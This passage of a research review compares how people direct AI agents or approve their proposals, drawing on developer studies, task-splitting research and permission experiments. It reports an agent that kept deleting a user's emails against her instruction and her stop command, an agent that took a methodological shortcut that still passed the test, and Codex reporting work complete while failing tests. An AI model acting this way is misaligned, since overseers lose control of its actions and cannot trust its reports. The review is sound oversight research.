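The proposer's position is even stronger if it controls what the owner learns about the options. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds that the proposer gains by revealing part of the truth when the two sides' interests are far enough apart. An owner who asks for alternatives should therefore ask for evidence too. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), her approval is meaningful only if she can also see the objections to a proposal and request further checks.

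Her last resort is to replace the agent. If a different one would leave her 3 away from what she wants, counting the trouble of switching, she can refuse anything beyond 3, and the first agent can no longer get 6 approved. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's job would give voters what they want or leave the setter with some of its power. For AI agents, the answer depends partly on how different the competitors are. Two agents built on the same underlying model may both lean towards 10, in which case the second offer will be little better than the first.

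Switching agents is also much easier before the job starts. Once the firm's customers are split between two databases, a new agent has to start from there.

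## How do people direct agents, and where does direction fail?

An owner who directs her agent can do better than one who approves its proposals, but only if her instructions come close to describing what she needs and the agent follows them. Most of the evidence on both conditions comes from software developers, who adopted agents early and often use them every day.

### What developers do before the agent starts

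*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings mostly reflect well-equipped teams at one company. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing what it produced.

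All the participants thought that agents need limits, but they put very different amounts of effort into setting them. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of basic project instructions for the agent. A third had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt that they had little control whatever they did. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because participants relied mainly on the prompt for each task and less on standing instructions.

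Developers also put a lot of effort into planning. They would ask the agent for a plan, question it ("why do you think we need two classes?") and send it back. When an agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the central lines of code and left the rest to the agent. Another had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, lose track of it, and decide differently a few hours later.

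In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. The drawings differ from Sheridan's older cycle of supervisory control. Planning and instructing, once separate stages, have merged because an agent can act directly on a plan in plain language. Developers also write down what they learn in files for the agent to read next time, whereas Sheridan's operator used what she learned to improve her own understanding. The researchers had shown the developers Sheridan's cycle before asking them to draw, which may have influenced the results.

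### Why developers rarely watch

Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did usually skimmed it. The developers split large jobs into small ones, and the researchers suspect they read so little because the agent finished each job quickly and a glance at the result seemed enough. One developer also found that correcting an agent that had gone off course didn't bring it back, so the only fix was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

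The developers in Park and colleagues' study also looked away when an agent could run for a long time without them, so small jobs can't fully explain why developers stop watching. They counted waiting as a separate stage of supervision and spent it planning the next job or watching YouTube. The researchers also analysed 102 Reddit threads from mid-2026, in which one developer credited good planning with letting agents run "for days without interruption". Developers seem to stop watching whenever they trust the preparation, however long the job takes. Their oversight then depends on the plan they made beforehand and the checks they make afterwards.

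### Splitting a job into pieces that someone can check

Splitting a job into small pieces at the planning stage makes the agent's work easier to check. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that each piece should be "testable independently" and have few side effects. If a piece of code must return a known output for a known input, the agent has little left to decide, and a test can show whether it decided correctly. Small pieces also limit how much developers have to reread after each fix, when they review the work again because the agent may have changed something else.

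On Reddit, developers recommended writing a "definition of done" before the agent starts. For example, it might require that one named test passes and that only one named file changes. A change to any other file then counts as overreach, and a person can spot it without understanding the code.

Experimental evidence suggests that work is easier to check in small pieces. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes an experiment in which people repaired programs that a model had written for programming contests. Experts spent at least 68 minutes and repaired 56.7% of the programs, while non-experts spent at least 74 minutes and repaired 30%. When another model first split the programs into parts, people worked faster, and non-experts did about as well as unassisted experts. But a contest problem has a complete statement and a definite right answer,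 unlike an instruction such as "move our customers to the new system".

AI safety researchers have long hoped that splitting tasks into parts would let people supervise work that is too hard for them to judge as a whole. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which people answer small questions and an AI learns to reproduce and extend their reasoning. A related idea is factored cognition, which *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) defines as breaking a complex task into many smaller, mostly independent ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts a 2021 project that summarised whole books by first summarising their parts as an early success.

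Many jobs don't divide into independent parts. In the database move, each step uses the previous step's output, so an error in the export carries through to the end. Later researchers have made more modest claims about splitting. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes splitting tasks so that only the hard pieces go to a person, and calls it an open question which tasks can usefully be split. For tasks that can't easily be split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes having specialists rule out wrong answers within their own fields.

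Splitting can also hide faults that appear only when the parts are combined. Suppose the owner has the agent test each part of the move separately. The export writes all 4,210 customers, the import reads all 4,210, and both tests pass. But the export records what customers owe in cents and the import reads the amounts as dollars, so every balance is a hundred times too large. More parts mean more places for such a mismatch, since four parts form 6 pairs and twenty form 190. Most pairs never exchange data, but somebody has to know which ones do.

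Passi and Singh came across a fault of this kind during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent labels when a fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. It combines data on the leg's speed with a separate record of when the fly was walking, and the two have to match frame by frame. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. When this happens, the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

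Only a check on the combined result will catch such a fault. The third part of the owner's plan is such a check, since it compares the trial copy with the original. It would reveal the wrong balances if it compared the amounts, but not if it only counted the customers.

### Who checks the checks?

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer suggested that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to work in roughly this way. She had no formal training in software but used coding agents to build a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice.

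Since she couldn't realistically review the code, she had other agents review it. She described each feature, approved or revised the agent's approach, tried the result on a private copy and decided what went live. File permissions prevented the agents from accessing the real data. She delegated most of the technical work but kept the decisions with lasting consequences, which she could make without reading code.

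This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, but less well for things she knew about only through other software. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 10 checks out of 100 failed to run and the other 90 passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious case, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the service.

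The operator came to distrust any test she had not seen fail. She had faults recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them, which people can do without being able to read the code. But Ferris and Bonilla studied only one platform and can't say whether her methods reduced the number of defects.

### How much detail is enough?

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. Another had to tell the agent to use Python even when this seemed obvious. If the instructions need enough detail, writing them takes more effort than the agent saves.

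The biologists in Passi and Singh's study also argued about how much detail to put in a prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps and helper code. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The team also worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. An owner who only wants her records moved wouldn't mind giving the agent the solution, but she may not know the method well enough to write it down.

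More detail can also make an agent perform worse. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 attempts by agents to fix faults in real software under eight versions of a plan. The standard plan was to find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, fix it, and check the fix. Agents fixed more faults with this plan than with none, and still more when reminded of it every five steps. But a poor plan was worse than no plan, and even sensible extra steps could lower the success rate if they didn't fit how the model usually worked. The four models were small or are now old, so the effects may be weaker in current agents.

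Human-factors researchers worked on the same problem long before language models. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, based their solution on a sports team's playbook. A coach who calls a play can give the whole team detailed instructions in a word or two, because everyone has already learned the play. In their prototype for planning uninhabited aircraft missions, the person and the machine share a model of the task with several levels. The person can delegate a large task as a whole or specify parts of it herself, choosing the level of detail each time.

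An earlier study, *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005), tested a simple playbook with people who supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could call plays, steer the robots by hand, or do both. The study concluded that this kind of interface improved performance.

The owner could save her four-part move as a play and just name it next time. Developers do something similar when they keep reusable instructions for their agents. But a play in these older systems started a routine that engineers had programmed, whereas a language model interprets its instructions again for each job.

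### Requirements that nobody writes down

Experienced developers expect code to be secure, fast and easy to maintain without anyone saying so. A coworker would usually infer these requirements, but developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents tend to overlook what the plan leaves out. The files of standing instructions that developers write for agents often omit such requirements too. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that 75.9% covered test procedures, but only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% covered performance.

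The missing instructions show that most developers left security to the agent. The resulting software may still have been safe, because an agent can write secure code without being told to. People often recognise a requirement only when they see a result that breaks it. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture everything the developer intends, and that the agent's guesses "only become visible" at review. The owner of our small firm learned in the same way that customer records can share an email address.

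Reviewers can notice an agent's wrong guess only if they know what a right one looks like. Yet developers tended to trust the agent when they worked with unfamiliar tools. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

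### When the plan differs from the work

Developers who had worked hard on a plan often treated it as a record of what the agent did. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan. In Liu and colleagues' study, an agent running on GPT-5 mini usually skipped the step of reproducing the fault. Another, running on DeepSeek-V3, rarely did anything outside the plan but often left out steps or changed their order.

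Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misread the goal when it makes a plan, or depart from the plan when it carries it out. In their clearest example, from biology, an agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a small light switched on and off, and had to compare their speed with the light on and off. The correct method was to calculate the averages for each fly and then average those averages across the group.

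The agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the range that the test accepted. The scientists had to review its method to discover that it had skipped the averages for each fly and used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

A biologist needs the method to be right because the conclusion depends on it. An owner who only wants an answer might care less, but she should still worry that the method will fail on the next set of data. Suppose the flies average 10 millimetres a second and the test accepts any answer within 5% of that. If the agent uses one fly to represent the whole group, it passes with a fly that moves at 10.3 and fails with one that moves at 12. The agent makes the same mistake both times, but the test catches it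 only when the chosen fly's speed is more than 5% from the average.

The scientists would probably have noticed the shortcut if they had split the task differently and asked for a table with one row per fly before the final average, because the repeated figures would have looked wrong at once. Splitting a task helps oversight when the work is divided at the steps where a shortcut would matter, and choosing those steps takes knowledge of both the subject and the agent.

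### Instructions that nothing enforces

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the agent started deleting anyway. She sent it messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

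Yue explained that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a job runs long, the software replaces earlier material with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait for her approval, and this removed the approval step.

She had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it obeyed her. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called this a "rookie mistake". Testing first was sensible, but the toy inbox was too small to trigger the problem. The owner's trial run could mislead her in the same way if she used fifty records instead of the full set.

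Afterwards, the agent admitted it had broken her rule and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise offers no protection, because the next compaction could remove it too.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident with a smaller model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost Yue's rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the rule just after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why the reminder didn't always work.

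Larger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents kept three rules against cheating while they rebuilt an existing program. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as instructions about what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its goal and progress from the files it has written, whereas a limit may exist only in the conversation. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But if the pattern persists, agents on long jobs will tend to lose the limits their owners set while still pursuing the goal.

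Writing the rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session makes them harder to lose, but doesn't ensure that the agent obeys them. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with 6,541 code changes that agents had made in 268 projects. For rules that a program could check, agents complied more often than not. But the rules split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those that they essentially never followed. An owner can therefore test each rule to get some idea of whether agents will follow it.

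Rules can also conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file of rules. One rule required them to do exactly what the task specified, and another required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks hadn't specified. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the work complete while failing more than half of those tests. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and had written the tests to favour the task over the safeguard rule. An owner who adds a rule after every mishap could easily create a similar conflict.

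Software can enforce some rules whatever the model does. Claude Code, for instance, has settings that block particular commands. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined the security rules that developers had written in 481 Claude Code instruction files. Only about 4–16% of the rules it detected had a built-in setting that could enforce them, depending on how exact a match was required. A setting can block a named command, but enforcing "never commit secrets or tokens" requires recognising a secret. Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, so developers can't tell from it which ones the software will enforce.

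Yan didn't count settings that would also block many safe actions, so someone willing to use those settings can enforce more than these figures suggest. Developers can also write a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One developer on Reddit contrasted hooks with written guidance, which a model can read and then stop following as other material accumulates.

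Yue's rule would have been easier to enforce than most. A login that let the agent read her email but not delete it would have kept working after any number of compactions, though she would have had to delete the emails herself.

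## Which form did better when experiments compared them?

The developers in these studies never did the same job both ways, so their experience can't show whether directing or approving works better. Researchers can test this by giving similar people the same work and changing only how they oversee the agent. Ideally, one group would direct the agent through the whole job while another only approved its proposals.

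The closest experiments each cover part of the comparison between directing and approving. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares standing rules with permission prompts. Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994) compares pilots who planned a route themselves with pilots who started from a computer's suggestion. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit an agent's plan, approve its actions, or do both.

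| Experiment | Part of directing it tests | What people do on the approving side |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | Setting limits, with one rule for each of four classes of action | Allow or deny every action |
| Layton and colleagues | Writing the plan, or setting limits on the computer's plan | Judge a route that the computer suggests |
| He and colleagues | Editing a plan that the agent drafted | Approve or correct each action |

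The researchers chose the goal in all three experiments, so none of them tests how well people set one.

### Standing rules against a prompt for every action

Yan studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of the day's 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or reading the user's private messages.

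One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. Another 44 had help from an AI model, which let eight actions run and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

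| | Approving everything | AI review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more overreaching actions got through per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with AI review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either, although a longer trial might have shown a saving, since people write their rules only once.

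### Rules that decided nothing

The rules performed badly mainly because most of them only made the agent send a permission prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. With an "ask" rule, people were still approving actions rather than directing the agent in advance.

| Rule | Overreach actions it covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
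| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, people had approved 133 at a prompt. The "allow" and "never" rules together blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered (67%), while people blocked only 33% of those that "ask" rules referred to them.

Yan didn't assign the rules, so the results don't show that a decisive rule doubles protection. Someone who chooses "never" is probably stricter to begin with and might have refused most of the same actions at a prompt. The 67% also depends heavily on one category. Ten people chose "never" for private information, which covered two actions each, so that category accounts for 20 of the 31 blocks.

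People often had a good reason to choose "ask". Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. For spending, these were a small fee for a ride they had requested and a lounge pass they hadn't. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who had answered the two examples differently and now had to fit both answers into one rule. For spending, "allow" would let the assistant buy the lounge pass, while "never" would stop it from booking the ride. The owner of our small firm would have the same trouble with a rule against all deletion, which would protect her old customer table but also stop the agent from clearing out its temporary files.

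A strict rule on private information would have blocked no legitimate actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they couldn't have known what would come up that day. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, the rules group would have blocked about 54% of all overreach, matching AI review but falling slightly short of requiring approval for every action.

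The high approval rate among people with "ask" rules is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action, and their rate was higher for each of the seven actions. Selection explains some of this, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts. But it can explain little of the difference for spending, where 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask". Of those 31, 19 agreed to buy $12 travel insurance, compared with only 12 of the 34 people who were asked about every action. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel that they have already dealt with the risk. Yan could not test this, but participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs.

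Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule had to decide whether to allow a kind of overreach that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never do. They approved it in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. They may have had good reasons, since a particular $12 purchase can look more sensible than "an optional add-on". But if their earlier answer was better, a "never" rule would have enforced it.

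### Was all of it really overreach?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the person minded. One of the seven overreaching actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the people who had to approve every action, 30 of 34 allowed the call, as did all 31 who saw it under an "ask" rule. Without the call, the blocking rates rise to 68% for approving every action, 60% for AI review and about 45% for rules, so the order stays the same.

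The designs differed much less in how often the assistant's actions matched what people had earlier said they wanted. The actions matched 75% of the time when people approved everything and 74% with AI review. Rules scored an estimated 3.3 points below AI review, a difference that could easily be chance. So the rules let through more actions that the tasks didn't need, but not clearly more that people had objected to.

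Another doubt about Yan's result is that 19 of the 35 people in the rules group were not randomly assigned. The group was too small after the first round, so all later recruits joined it. But the gap between rules and approving everything was 25.0 points among first-round participants alone, so the later recruits didn't create it.

The experiment also favored the rules by giving every action a category that the researcher had checked in advance, so a "never" rule always worked. Yan separately tested an AI model that sorted real software tools into categories from their descriptions. With that model, "never" rules would have missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% that they should have let through. Some tools that people wanted to block would therefore get through even if they chose "never" every time.

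The result is therefore evidence against using four broad rules to set limits. It provides little evidence about directing as a whole, because participants supervised somebody else's script and couldn't narrow the task, divide it up or tell the assistant which information it would need.

### Why did these reviewers catch more than Anthropic's testers?

People who had to approve every action in this experiment stopped 60% of the overreach while refusing only about 6% of the required actions. By comparison, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

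The shorter session probably explains little of the difference. Nobody in Yan's experiment answered more than 18 prompts, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Describing requests in plain language is more promising. "Read your private messages" tells people what will happen, whereas a coding agent's prompt may show only a line of code. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers also approved fewer unsafe requests when the display showed an action's combined effect.

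Overreach was also far more common than dangerous requests were for the testers. Unsafe requests were about as common as overreach in Wauters's game and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and people there also refused far more of them than the testers did. The signal-detection formula gives an estimate of how much frequency alone could matter. Someone who refuses 60% of overreach and 6% of required actions has a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.8. If she kept that sensitivity but only one request in 300 was dangerous, and she considered a miss ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, her best policy would catch about 16% of the dangerous requests, close to the testers' rate. This calculation is rough because it treats everyone as one reviewer and assumes how much worse a miss is than a wrong refusal, but it shows that the two groups needn't have differed in ability.

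Yan's participants also knew what to look for. Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user hadn't requested, and most of these closely resembled what the assistant in the experiment later tried. They only had to supervise, while the testers had coding to do. A participant could also have turned down a lounge pass because she didn't want one, without noticing that anything was wrong.

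Most of these conditions help people who approve, and daily use of an agent offers few of them. A "never" rule works just as well when danger is rare. Suppose people in both groups had refused only 13.6% of the overreach they saw at a prompt. Asking people to approve each action would have stopped 13.6% of the overreach. The rules would still have blocked 31 actions automatically, and people would have refused about 27 of the 199 sent back to them, stopping 24% in total. If the people with rules had also been more lenient at prompts than the other group, by the same ratio as in the experiment, the total would have been about 19%. These estimates assume they would have written the same rules, but they suggest the ranking could reverse when reviewers are less alert.

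### Drawing a route or starting from a suggestion

Layton and colleagues tested a different part of directing, writing the plan. They asked each of 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute four flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

In the drawing version, pilots built a route by clicking points on a map, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. The limits version added a search tool that found the shortest route within the limits a pilot set on turbulence and rain. The suggestion version had all of these tools and also proposed a route as soon as the flight appeared.

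Setting limits for the program resembles directing an agent. Drawing goes beyond directing, because the pilot does most of the planning himself. The suggestion version is close to plan approval, except that the pilot could always build a different plan.

The program helped pilots choose a route on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. They could pass a line of storms to the north, with the wind behind them, or to the south, against it. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, four went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of those ten hadn't looked at the winds. All ten pilots who received a suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could set limits.

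On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program gave bad advice because it treated the weather forecast as certain. It suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and closed the gap. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten with the limits version and only one of the ten who drew their own routes.

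The difference between four and one is suggestive, but if the versions made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about three times in ten. Evidence from another flight makes the effect more believable. On a trip from Portland to the Chicago area, pilots who drew their routes had to decide at each point how close to pass to a storm. This led them to study the map and consider that the forecast might be wrong, and six of the ten stayed farther from the storm than the program's route did. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other two versions took the program's route. All of these routes were acceptable, but the pilots who drew their own had thought about the uncertainty that made the San Antonio suggestion dangerous.

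Setting limits didn't help much with that suggestion and could even produce it. If a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, the program returned the route between the storms, but it returned a better route to the west if he accepted a little of both. Similarly, an owner who forbids any interruption to her business while the agent moves her customer records might rule out the slow, safe method and leave the agent only a risky one.

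Nine of the ten pilots in the suggestion group explored different directions in detail for the flight with the bad suggestion, more than in either of the other groups, so those who accepted it hadn't simply trusted the computer. Several plotted the western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence near its end, and went back to the suggestion, which they hadn't examined as critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. People who compare a proposal with alternatives can therefore still favour it if they find a fault in each alternative.

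Drawing a route did not guarantee a good plan either. The one pilot who drew the eastern route chose each leg by looking only at the next stretch of weather and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues conclude that keeping people involved in a task is too simple a principle for avoiding bad decisions.

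### When people edit an agent's plan

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 participants recruited online used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a repair. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. It ran in a simulation, so nobody's money was at risk.

People were in one of four groups. The first could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The second could check each action before it ran, then approve it, send the agent comments or specify a different action. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result, for all six tasks together and for the three where involvement made the clearest difference.

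| Task | Neither | Checked actions | Edited the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, the groups didn't differ reliably, because involvement helped in some tasks and did harm in others. In the currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. People who edited the plan could fix this by splitting the step, though few did. People who only checked actions couldn't fix it, because the experiment didn't let anyone add a step once the plan had started. Their 0% therefore results from the interface and doesn't show that they failed to notice the problem.

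The agent's plan for the alarm was already right, and people who edited it made it worse. On a five-point scale of plan quality, editing lowered it from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Editing also worsened the other sound plans, but by less, while it raised the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4. The models of vetoes and amendments predict this pattern, since they imply that a person should change a proposal only if she expects her own errors to be smaller than the agent's. These participants often couldn't tell whether theirs would be. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and admitted that a couple of them had needed another look.

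He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The currency exchange is the clearest test because the original plan always failed. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% distrusted it. These rates are close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, although these participants had only six plans to judge and little reason to be tired. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. Experts rated the plan for paying a credit card bill 3 out of 5, but the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without help.

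Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check its choice got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't. Even with checking, most trips went wrong, perhaps partly because He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now well out of date. Across all the tasks, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan had earned top marks. A current agent would probably write better plans and follow them more reliably. People would then have fewer errors to catch and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

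He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The 124 people who could check actions did much more than approve or refuse them. They replaced the agent's choice with one of their own 445 times, and each replacement counts as directing by the test of who writes the options. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting people correct an agent while it works than for asking them only to approve or refuse its actions.

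Correcting an agent partway can also be quicker, because an error caught early doesn't carry through the rest of the job. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people confirmed an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. They finished their tasks 13.5% faster, and 81% of them preferred working this way.

### Preventing problems or catching them

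An oversight method can reduce harm by making bad actions less common or by helping people stop the ones that still occur. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, some of which centred on a plan.

Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the ones they could see. Having the controls to intervene wasn't enough, because whether people stepped in also depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for a decision. Chen and colleagues had too few participants to settle the question. A plan-based strategy may also involve writing the plan, editing it or merely accepting it.

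The results for pilots and rule-writers divide the same way. Pilots who drew their own routes seldom faced the bad route, because they hadn't started from the computer's suggestion. A "never" rule blocked an action before anyone could be asked to approve it. But people who had written "ask" rules were no better at refusing overreach when it appeared, and in Yan's experiment they were worse. If the owner plans her database move carefully, she can expect fewer bad merges, but she may be no more likely to notice one on her screen.

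## How does human involvement shrink under each form?

The experiments that compared directing with approving covered only short periods, but people use agents for months and change how they supervise them over that time. The fullest record of these changes comes from Anthropic, which can analyse how people use Claude Code.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and measures work in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

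| Measure | Earlier or newer | Later or more experienced | What Anthropic compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (one in a thousand lasts longer) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Autumn 2025 and January 2026 |

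The first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience, who may differ in other ways too. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users taking time to change that setting.

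The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were also growing more trusting and more ambitious. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

By June 2026, many users had cut down on prompts in other ways. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python script to do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and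 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

A standing rule is normally a form of directing, but a rule that allows every Python script sets hardly any limit. Many of these users had simply stopped approving, although counting only their rules would make it look as if they were directing more.

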